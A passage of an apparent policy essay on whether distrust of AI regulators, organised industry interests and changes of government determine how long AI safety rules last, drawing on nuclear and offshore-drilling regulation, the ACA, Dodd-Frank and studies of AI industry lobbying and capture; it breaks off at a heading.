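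Whether a corrupt AI regulator would be better than none depends on which companies buy their way past it. In the model, all uncivic entrepreneurs do equal damage, so it doesn't matter that the most productive ones get through. In AI, the companies with the most to spend on influence are probably also the ones building the most capable models, which may be the most dangerous. If damage rises in proportion to output but still averages 2, the benefit of the corrupt rule in a wholly uncivic society falls from 0.875 to 0.375. The rule is still worth having, but voters would have less reason to defend it.

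Another limit is that the research mainly measures trust in other people and in companies. Distrust of officials has little effect where the surveys measure it separately. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that distrust of companies makes people want rules and distrust of the regulator does little to weaken that demand. The rules studied are also unlike AI safety rules, since steps for opening a business and legal controls on wages have little in common with testing a model for dangerous abilities.

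Public demand for a rule also doesn't ensure that the rule survives. The model leaves out lobbyists, courts and the filibuster, so voters get the policy they want as soon as they vote. In the model, rules last because regulation makes a whole population less honest. This mechanism fits AI poorly, since most people will never have a chance to bribe an AI regulator.

### Two agencies that critics thought too lax

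American history offers some evidence that safety rules can survive distrust of the regulator. In at least two cases, the government broke up a safety agency that critics thought was too close to its industry, but kept the rules.

The first was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to *Governing Legislation*, a guide by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC was responsible for making nuclear weapons, developing civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. During the 1960s, more and more critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were not rigorous enough. By 1974, the NRC says, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote the industry and regulate it.

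In October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate research agency took over development and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Opponents later tried to dismantle both the NRC and the department, but failed.

The rules outlived the AEC, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is still in force and Congress amended it as recently as 2024. The 1974 law also made the rules stricter in at least one respect. Environmental Law Reporter's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* explains that directors and responsible officers of nuclear firms must tell the NRC if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, and that they face a civil penalty if they knowingly fail to. The NRC tightened its oversight much further after the 1979 accident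 at the Three Mile Island power plant, so the change of agency was not the only cause of stricter regulation.

The second was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior. It oversaw the safety of offshore drilling and collected the government's revenue from it. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). The commission's co-chairman, Bob Graham, said that the regulators were "consistently outmatched" and lacked the expertise to enforce the rules (KUNC, *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched*, 2011).

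The Interior Department began to split up the service within weeks of the explosion. By late 2011, one office collected revenue, one bureau handled leasing, and another, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), oversaw safety. The written rules also became stricter. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* describes a 2016 rule that set new requirements for well design, real-time monitoring and blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well when operators lose control of it.

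Enforcement improved less. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BSEE still had not fully fixed the weaknesses in investigation and enforcement that inquiries had identified after the spill. It also found that BSEE had reversed some of the reforms to environmental oversight. One of the auditors nevertheless thought that BSEE had made much progress overall, and credited its regional staff more than its leaders, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*.

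The stricter rules have also been less durable than the nuclear ones. BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule by the time the first Trump administration relaxed it in 2019. The Biden administration revised it again in 2023. In February 2026 BSEE proposed to give companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and to stop requiring them to submit their independent inspectors' qualifications for review. The Interior Department has also moved to ease safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

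In July 2026 the Department of the Interior merged the safety and leasing bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves revenue collection separate and keeps all existing regulations in force. According to the order, the disaster resulted mainly from mistakes by the companies, not from how the old service was organised. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators warned the merger could harm safety oversight. Both bureaus had already lost scores of staff, as Northey and Stevenson (2026) reported in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. A smaller workforce could leave the rules in force but poorly enforced.

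Legal form probably explains part of the contrast. Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion by statute, and the separation has lasted more than fifty years. The Interior Secretary separated offshore safety from leasing by departmental order, and another secretary reversed that with a new order less than fifteen years later.

Both cases support the claim that people can lose faith in a regulator without losing interest in its rules. But the critics in these accounts are mostly politicians, investigators and campaigners, and no opinion poll shows that the wider public agreed with them. The Deepwater Horizon disaster may also have caused both the distrust and the stricter rules. Two cases are also too few to show how often rules survive in this way.

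### Laxity and overreach

Distrust of regulators preceded stricter rules in the nuclear and offshore cases, but during the pandemic distrust of health officials preceded laws that cut their powers. The most likely explanation for the difference is that opponents of the health orders thought officials had used too much power, while critics of the AEC and MMS thought the regulators had used too little.

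The economic model covers both complaints. A corrupt official who lets a polluter through is too lax, and an honest one who turns away a harmless business is overreaching. Which failing matters more depends on how many businesses are harmful. When 90% of people are civic, nearly all the entrepreneurs the rule hurts are harmless, and society would be better off without it. When only 20% are civic, the damage comes from the people officials let in, and society would want a stricter rule. Two voters who agree about how an AI regulator behaves could therefore disagree about whether to keep its rules, because one thinks most developers are responsible and the other does not.

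This suggests a claim that researchers could test:

- People who distrust a regulator because they think it is too lax will support stricter rules and oppose repeal.
- People who distrust it because they think it overreaches will support weaker rules or repeal.

A survey could ask people why they distrust an AI regulator and whether they would keep, strengthen or repeal a particular rule. If those who complained of laxity were just as willing as other distrustful people to repeal it, the claim would be wrong. A survey that measured only the amount of distrust would miss any difference between the two groups, since they could cancel each other out in the average. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) found that trusting people in 68 democracies held more moderate views about government intervention, which hints that distrust may push some people towards much more regulation and others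 towards much less.

Some people will not fit either group. Someone who thinks an AI regulator is too lenient with the largest developers and demands too much paperwork from small ones could reasonably want to reform its rules or to scrap them. Others may think the regulator is too lax, as critics of the AEC did, but consider it so weak that its rules aren't worth defending. They would do nothing to stop a repeal.

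## The view that organised interests and changes of government decide what lasts

On a third view, public trust in the regulator makes little difference to whether a rule lasts, because voters usually do nothing to stop a repeal and leave the outcome to people with more at stake. Companies that dislike a rule keep working against it after everyone else has lost interest, and politicians who opposed it try to undo it when they win power.

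### Why four companies can outlast the public

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups whose members each have a lot to lose so often beat large groups whose members each have little to lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing rule costs each of four AI developers $100 million a year and is worth $10 a year to each of 260 million adults. The rule is well worth having, since the public gains $2.6 billion a year and the companies lose $400 million. A developer could still sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars to get rid of it. Few citizens would give up an afternoon to protect $10, especially since one more letter to a senator would hardly change the result and anyone who writes nothing benefits equally if the rule survives.

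George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation in the 1970s. Each firm in an industry has more at stake than each customer, and firms are easier to organise, so they tend to win more political influence.

This argument does not depend on what people think of the regulator, because a citizen who trusts it completely has hardly more reason to write the letter than one who thinks it is useless.

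Olson's logic explains why many government benefits are hard to repeal. As the political scientist Jordan Ragusa points out in Econlib, ending a benefit imposes heavy losses on the people who receive it and spreads the savings thinly over everyone else. Repealing an AI safety rule would do the reverse, saving a few companies a great deal while exposing everyone else to slightly more risk.

### What keeps a reform in place

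Some rules last even though their beneficiaries are scattered. Summarising his book *Reforms at Risk* in a 2021 Niskanen Center podcast, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that reforms last longer when they build a coalition with a stake in them, lead businesses or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken the institutions their opponents rely on.

Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), describe a reform that did these things and another that did not. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set an end date for the agency that had protected them from competition. The airlines then reorganised, and those that could not adapt merged or went out of business. Returning to regulation would have been costly for the survivors.

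A reform can be undone without a change of party. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks for particular groups, but Congress left its procedures for passing tax bills unchanged. Lobbyists went back to the same committees and got new tax breaks. Congress began undoing the reform under George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when it passed and who pushed for some of the new corporate tax breaks himself.

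When a law's benefits arrive can also affect whether it lasts. The original Social Security law of 1935 started collecting payroll taxes in 1937 but would not have paid pensions until 1942. In 1939 Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 and made them more generous. The programme eventually became one of the most popular in the country.

Even people who benefit from a law may turn against it if they misunderstand its cost. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The richest beneficiaries were to pay up to $800 extra, but opponents falsely claimed that everyone would. Support collapsed, even among the low-income pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

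### The banking rules of 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 resembles an AI safety rule more closely than the other laws that Patashnik and Zelizer examine. Congress passed it after the 2008 financial crisis to make another one less likely. Its main benefit is the absence of a disaster, and its costs fall on a small, rich industry.

When the law passed, a large majority of voters, including six in ten Republicans, supported tighter regulation of banks. But Patashnik and Zelizer cite research showing that many also doubted whether the government would regulate finance in the public interest. Americans today hold much the same two views about AI.

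Dodd-Frank left regulators to write hundreds of specific rules, and the industry concentrated on these details. In the first three months of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the law. By September 2013 regulators had missed 61% of the 280 deadlines that had passed. Republicans in Congress refused to raise the agencies' budgets by much, which weakened enforcement in a way that few voters would notice. According to one account that Patashnik and Zelizer quote, the banks preferred to keep a diluted version of the law that freed their most profitable activities and still gave them political cover, rather than repeal it fully.

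Patashnik and Zelizer think the public had good reasons for its doubts, but they put more weight on the industry's undiminished power and the regulators' limited capacity. They do not test whether a more trusting public would have defended the law better. They think voters were unlikely to come to rely on the law because its benefits were so diffuse and distant.

### When opponents organise

Patashnik's later work is about why some policies provoke a backlash. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik, 2019) defines backlash as people or organisations mobilising against a policy during or after its enactment. His 2023 book *Countermobilization* argues that opponents need a motive, the means to organise and an opportunity to act, as SoRelle (2025) explains in a review. A frontier developer facing an expensive testing rule would have all three. It could afford lobbyists and lawyers, and if Congress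 turned it down, it could try the agencies, the courts or a state legislature.

*Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (Patashnik, 2022) examines whether backlash has become more common by coding 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word about domestic policy. The peak years were 1964 and 1966, when most of the articles concerned civil rights, followed by 2017, 2016 and 2019. By the 2010s backlash had spread to health care, trade, immigration and other subjects, and most of it came from conservatives. The count partly reflects how readily journalists use the word. SoRelle also objects that Patashnik's definition includes ordinary interest-group politics, and suggests keeping the term for reactions to a loss of status. Lobbying by AI companies would mostly fall outside that narrower definition, but it could still end a rule.

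Consumers can also revolt against a safety rule, as they did in the 1970s when a federal mandate required new cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the driver buckled up. An AI rule that made a chatbot refuse ordinary requests might provoke a similar backlash.

### The odds of lasting ten years

Case studies can't show how often policies fail. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell measured it for federal programmes.

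Patashnik and Zelizer estimate that a spending programme has a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, after which the risk slowly declines. In the Niskanen Center podcast, Patashnik gave a second figure from the same research, a 4 to 5% chance each year that a programme will end or change into something different. With a 1% risk of ending each year, a programme's chance of lasting ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

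A programme is more likely to end when the Congress that inherits it has a different party make-up from the one that created it. The table shows what would happen if a hostile Congress doubled both risks for the whole decade. The doubling is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate from the study.

| What might happen | Annual risk | Chance of avoiding it for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The programme ends | 1% | 90% |
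| The programme ends, risk doubled | 2% | 82% |
| The programme ends or changes | 4.5% | 63% |
| The programme ends or changes, risk doubled | 9% | 39% |

Most programmes would still exist after even a decade of hostile government, but fewer than half would be unchanged. Counting only outright repeals would therefore miss much of the effect of a change of government.

However, these were spending programmes, and most had recipients who would complain if the money stopped. A rule that pays nobody might not last as long.

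### When Congress repeals its own laws

For their book, Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead compared repeals with other types of bill introduced in Congress over 60 years, including reauthorisations, amendments, spending bills and entirely new laws. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber or become law, even after allowing for other differences between bills. Ragusa argues in Econlib that this is partly because a repeal leaves little to bargain over. The sponsors of a new law can add something for each doubtful member, but a vote on repeal is close to take-it-or-leave-it.

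Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, also collected major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and modelled how long laws lasted before Congress repealed them. The two conditions that mattered most were the majority party's ideological unity and a long time in the minority before it took power, and each strengthened the other's effect. In 1995, when Republicans took both chambers after decades mostly out of power, the model implies that a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity would have made repeal about three times as likely. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

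One-party control of the government, by contrast, only weakly predicted repeal. Ragusa also reports little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. If that holds for AI, a regulator's good record would give its rules little protection from a hostile majority.

Party control of Congress now changes more often than it used to. According to the Republican magazine Ripon Forum, at least one chamber changed hands in six of the 25 midterm elections from 1894 to 1990 and in seven of the eight from 1994 to 2022. The 2026 election makes it eight of nine. Frequent turnover gives opponents more chances to attack a rule, but it also means that few majorities return after a long absence with a backlog of laws they want to repeal. On Ragusa and Birkhead's findings, the first effect would make repeal more likely and the second would make it less likely.

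A law's age also affects whether it lasts. According to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, the risk of repeal rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then falls. By that measure, the risk is still rising for almost every AI safety rule, and Colorado has already repealed an AI law that it passed in 2024. In the podcast, Patashnik cited Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that Congress is also more likely to repeal a law that only the majority party supported than one that drew half its votes from each party.

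### Executive orders that outlast a president

Even executive orders, the easiest rules to revoke, often last. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had revoked only about a quarter of them.

They argue that some orders last because revoking them would achieve little. If a president sells land or declassifies a document, a successor cannot easily undo it. Presidents revoked 21% of the orders with hard-to-reverse results and 30% of the others.

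The average order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, and the chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. But presidents of the same party made most of the revocations, and in 29% of cases presidents revoked their own orders. Many of these revocations were probably routine housekeeping.

Lowande and Poznansky code instructions to make rules or recommendations as reversible, so an order telling agencies to write AI testing standards would count as easily reversed. An order to publish test results the government already held would be much harder to undo.

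### The health law that survived

In 2010 Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act (ACA, or Obamacare) without any Republican votes. It subsidised private health insurance, expanded Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and stopped insurers from turning away people who were already ill. It also required most people to have insurance, which many resented. The main subsidies did not begin until 2014.

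The ACA had most of the weaknesses that this research identifies, and it faced unusually determined opponents. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, count the campaign against it as one of only three major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure. The others targeted Prohibition and part of a 1947 labour law. House Republicans voted more than 50 times to end the ACA while a Democratic president could veto any repeal. In 2017, when Republicans held the White House and both chambers, the House voted for repeal again and the Senate came within one vote of removing critical parts of the law.

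Patashnik and Zelizer predicted in 2013 that the ACA would most likely need a Democratic victory in 2016 to become secure, but it survived without one. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* attributes its survival partly to divisions among Republicans. Patashnik partly credits Medicaid, which had millions of recipients and the support of hospitals, insurers and many governors.

Public support for the Affordable Care Act was also higher after Republicans tried to repeal it. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2023), in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, used a survey that began with 1,200 adults in 2010 and returned to them in 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018, asking them to rate the law on a nine-point scale. After allowing for party, income, earlier opinions and other differences, support was about 0.4 points higher in 2018 than in the previous waves.

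The biggest gains in support came from unexpected groups. Strong Republicans' rating of the law rose from about 3 to about 4, while that of strong Democrats, already near 6, changed less. Ratings rose about 0.65 points more among people with incomes below $35,000 than among those with higher incomes. Support also rose sharply among people who said the law had not improved their own access to care. Strong Democrats said health care mattered more to their vote than before, while strong Republicans said it mattered less.

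Mettler and colleagues attribute the change to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoyed gaining it, and to the publicity the threat gave the law's benefits. They use the year 2018 as their measure of the threat, so it could also reflect anything else that changed public opinion between 2016 and 2018. They found no comparable shift in attitudes to Social Security spending or immigration, which makes a general shift in public mood a less likely explanation. Only 44% of the original respondents answered all five surveys.

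Research by Jacobs and Mettler on the law's first years found that people credited it with improving their access to care, but their overall opinion of it depended on their party and their trust in government. The later analysis did not include trust, so it can't show whether the threat of repeal weakened trust's influence on opinion.

The Affordable Care Act survived with some changes. Republicans cut the penalty for having no insurance to zero. Congress also repealed a tax on expensive health plans and abolished a board meant to restrain Medicare spending. Economists had considered both measures important for controlling costs, but neither had many obvious beneficiaries.

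More recently, the law has lost benefits that people could see. Congress made major changes to Medicaid in 2025 that should increase the number of uninsured people, according to KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation. The ACA's enhanced tax credits, which had made insurance cheaper, expired at the end of that year despite a government shutdown over them (KFF, *Cost Concerns and Coverage Changes*, 2026). Opponents did not need to pass a repeal because the credits had an end date. People choosing plans for 2027 face higher premium payments, and some face new eligibility rules (KFF, *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period*, 2026).

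### Who would miss an AI safety rule?

Defenders of the Affordable Care Act could point to people who would lose their insurance if it were repealed. Loss aversion should protect an AI safety rule much less, because people cannot see the rule's benefit and so are unlikely to fear losing it.

Mettler and colleagues doubt that many policies would get the protection the ACA got. They note that organised interests usually reverse regulations quietly, during technical work on the details, as with the Dodd-Frank rules, so the public sees no threat and does not react. Patashnik makes the related point that public health regulations may do a lot of good by slowing the spread of a disease but struggle to attract a broad coalition.

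| | Affordable Care Act | Dodd-Frank | Testing rule for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | People with subsidised or protected insurance | Anyone a financial crisis would have hurt | Anyone an AI accident or attack would have hurt |
| Can they tell? | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Organised supporters | Hospitals, insurers, many governors | Consumer advocates and a new consumer agency | Safety groups, perhaps auditors |
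| Main danger | Open repeal, cuts and expiry dates | Quiet changes to detailed rules | Probably quiet changes, or preemption |

The comparison is discouraging for AI rules, but policies with diffuse benefits can still last. Patashnik and Zelizer note that the Clean Air Act also became self-reinforcing. They say such policies usually last by changing institutions in favour of the general public or by providing income to organisations that then defend the policies. The audits in the House draft of June 2026 could create a small industry of such organisations.

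AI developers could probably reverse their investments more easily than the airlines did. A company that builds a testing team to satisfy a regulator can dismiss it after a repeal without redesigning its whole business. But developers may not unite in opposition, because a developer that already tests its models carefully might want the law to bind its rivals.

A serious AI accident would make a testing rule easier to pass and could give it many more defenders, but their attention might not last. Patashnik and Zelizer warned in 2013 that if the stock market were booming ten years later, opponents would find it easier to dismiss Dodd-Frank as a response to a long-ago crash. Opponents could dismiss the AI rule in the same way after a few years without another accident, even if the rule was what had prevented one.

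### Could distrust be hidden inside turnover?

Distrust might shorten a rule's life indirectly, by helping to cause a change of government. If voters who distrust the government vote out the party that passed a rule, and the new majority repeals it, a researcher will correctly record an effect of party turnover, even though distrust contributed to that turnover. None of the studies above compared rules under trusted regulators with rules under distrusted ones, so their results cannot show that trust is unimportant.

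Turnover may hide some of the effect of distrust, if distrust helps change who governs, but the hidden effect is small in this example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule has a 2% annual risk of repeal when its supporters govern and a 6% risk when its opponents do. If each side is equally likely to be in power in any year, the average risk is 4% and the rule has about a 66% chance of lasting ten years. If distrust raises the opponents' chance of being in power to 60%, the average risk becomes 4.4% and the ten-year chance falls only to about 64%. Even that ten-point increase is generous, given that Devine found a correlation of only −0.05 between trust and voting for challenger parties.

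If the opposing candidate has promised to revoke an executive order on the first day in office, anything that raises that candidate's chance of winning by ten percentage points lowers the order's chance of surviving by almost as much. Distrust could therefore matter a good deal for AI rules that depend on one president's signature, even if it matters little for statutes.

A change of government need not favour the opponents of regulation. Voters fed up with a government that has neglected AI might replace it with one that promises stricter rules. But few people are likely to think about an AI regulator when they choose a president.

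Distrust could also help companies without changing an election. Patashnik quotes the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, who list low trust in government among the things opponents exploit to create a backlash. A developer's lobbyists might more easily persuade legislators to weaken a rule if voters already believe its enforcers are incompetent. Distrust would then make the companies' campaign more effective, and both distrust and organised interests would help explain why the rule was weakened.

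Researchers could test whether distrust has its own effect by comparing similar rules in states where the same party stayed in power. If legislators weakened the rules more often where people distrusted the regulator, a change of party could not explain the difference. Researchers would also need to measure lobbying, since a company that wants a rule removed has a reason to encourage distrust of the regulator.

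## The view that distrust of AI regulators is often deserved

The fourth view is that people who doubt AI regulators often have good reason to, and that a company encouraging this distrust may be telling the truth. On this view, a rule that serves the companies it should restrain ought not to last, and winning public trust for it would only protect it.

In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says that more trust is "a stupid aim". She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else. She argues that institutions cannot rebuild trust by themselves, because other people give it, but they can behave well and offer simple evidence that they do. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions, which leaves the shop vulnerable to its customers. An AI regulator could similarly make itself vulnerable by publishing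 its test methods, so that outside researchers could catch its mistakes.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), O'Neill doubts that polls measure distrust well, since people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. She adds that behaviour is poor evidence of trust or mistrust when nobody can opt out. Nobody can opt out of an AI regulator, so polls are almost the only evidence of what people think of one. O'Neill also found little proof that institutions had become less trustworthy, and she does not claim that most distrust is deserved. Her argument supports making regulators trustworthy, but whether today's AI regulators are trustworthy depends on how companies influence them.

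### How companies influence AI policy

*AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites him for three conditions that make capture more likely: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025) adds that an industry gains political standing as it grows, so policymakers are in a race with it. If so, waiting for the technology to mature before regulating it would favour the companies.

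*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how this influence works. It draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each channel as important.

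| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would cost America its AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists arrange private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply the computing power that researchers need |
| Information management | 9 | Developers withhold details of their training data |
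| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers who "build stuff", or want to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm promises money to candidates who oppose regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies may be slowing the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies send comments on the same federal framework |

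The most frequently named channels of industry influence are legal and often useful. An official who does not understand a model has to ask someone who does, and the answer may be correct but selective. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent experts who had once fought cybercrime for the government. The experts mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer.

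The counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The interviewer had also shown them a list of channels, which may have prompted some answers. Still, the imbalance in access was large. Wei and colleagues cite research finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One interviewee said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry.

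Even so, most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those experts thought rules could add little to the barrier already created by "billion-dollar training runs". The interviews took place before the US, the UK or the EU had begun to enforce rules on general-purpose AI, so they could not show whether companies would capture enforcement.

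### Looking for capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over the market, evasion of the law, and influence on research and public debate. Two team members read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. After discussing their disagreements, they counted 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

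How often a mechanism appeared depended on which articles were chosen. Lobbying featured in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in 3% of the 75 Reuters reports from around three international AI summits. Before discussing their choices, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. If specialists with a shared list of definitions disagree this much, a member of the public reading the same story has little chance of telling capture from ordinary politics.

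Some of the mechanisms would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The list includes hyping a technology, sponsoring events and disregarding existing laws, but a company that pays a heavy fine for breaking a privacy law has, if anything, failed to capture the regulator. Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat corporate influence as an emergency, but a count of news reports cannot support that conclusion on its own. They acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation.

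Their stronger evidence concerns officials with a personal interest in the industry. They found ten reported cases of people moving between government and companies, with six in the US, three in the UK and one in France. In four of these cases, the official still owned part of a company while in office. That gives people a reason to distrust the official even if the investment never changes a decision.

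In the French case, Cédric O, a former digital minister, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI developer Mistral. He had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry, but two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently cited his lobbying for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements of the EU's AI Act. The final Act still imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. His move to Mistral is a fair reason for suspicion, but an attempt to weaken a law is capture only if it succeeds.

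### The charge from the left

Critics on the left say that companies support rules designed to exempt the products they already sell. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, says OpenAI's calls for regulation tend to specify artificial general intelligence or models above some threshold, which leaves out whatever is already in commercial use. She says companies expect to be regulated and back modest rules to head off bolder ones.

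*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) extends the suspicion to safety techniques. Companies present encryption and synthetic data as ways to protect privacy or reduce bias, but these techniques can also help companies put their data operations beyond the reach of existing law. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should openly confront capitalist interests and bring technological infrastructure under democratic control.

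Some of Wei and colleagues' interviews support this view. An AI ethics researcher said that companies keep attention on text and image generation so that police and military uses go ignored. Other interviewees objected to the voluntary safety policies that developers publish, because legislators may use them as the starting point for a law.

A threshold can also have an honest purpose. If the gravest dangers come from the most capable models, a rule that covers only those models targets the dangers and spares small firms the cost of complying. Companies keep releasing more capable models, so a threshold set above today's products won't exclude their products for long. The charge is more convincing against a company that supports rules for future models while lobbying against privacy or discrimination rules for its current ones.

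### Bootleggers and Baptists

Market liberals charge that safety rules protect large companies from competition. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, bases its argument on the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Without needing to conspire, both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they could then sell more illegal alcohol.

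In the AI version, the Baptists are safety advocates who sincerely warn of disaster. Legislators who know little about the technology adopt their view of the problem. Large developers then supply the expertise needed to write the law, and can define its categories so that the costs fall mainly on other firms. Because the law has a moral purpose, politicians can help the developers without appearing to favour them.

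R Street argues that fierce competition gives developers a motive to seek protection. It reports that five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. These figures show why an incumbent might want protection from competition, but not that any AI rule provides it. R Street also does not examine how a particular rule came to be written.

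Other industries, as well as AI developers, might capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others. A medical association could press for a ban on chatbots that give health advice and call it a safety measure. If the regulator agreed, it would be serving the medical profession and harming both patients and AI companies.

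R Street's remedy is private governance, in which insurers and other firms compete to set standards and certify models. A certifier that approved unsafe models would lose its credibility and then its customers. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as an example, but before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed, while the banks selling the investments paid their fees. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that AI auditors may also lack independence. Customers are also unlikely to punish a certifier for harm to strangers, such as the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf found that existing proposals against capture were also insufficient or underdeveloped.

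### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported California's SB 53, a law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its heavier duties, and Amodei said Anthropic had argued for such an exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

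If complying with a safety law cost every developer $10 million a year, to use an invented figure, that would be 10% of revenue for a company with $100 million, 2% for one with $500 million and 0.1% for one with $10 billion. The exemption would spare the smallest company this cost, but a company just above the exemption's limit of about $500 million would still spend twenty times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. Amodei's reply is therefore stronger for start-ups than for mid-sized rivals. Even for those rivals, though, $10 million would add only 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

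Anthropic was already publishing safety plans, so SB 53 required little new of it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to match it. But if matching it makes competitors' models safer, the public gains along with Anthropic. The small change required of Anthropic better supports the left's complaint that companies endorse rules which hardly change their own behaviour.

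### Money in the 2026 elections

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four of the interviews in early 2024. By the 2026 midterm elections, the industry was spending much more. Its best-known political group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set up its own super PACs.

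Leading the Future ran attack ads against a co-sponsor of New York's AI safety bill, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. Such ads could deter other legislators from sponsoring similar bills, even if they failed to defeat this one.

AI money also supported the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. When companies fund both campaigns, whichever side loses can say the result was bought. Lawmakers who support a rule may find it harder to defend if one of the companies it binds helped to elect them.

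Election spending probably contributes more to public belief in regulatory capture than its share of actual influence justifies. Voters see the ads and can look up many of the donors. Agenda-setting, which the experts named almost four times as often as election spending, happens in briefings and workshops that leave little public record.

### What would prove capture

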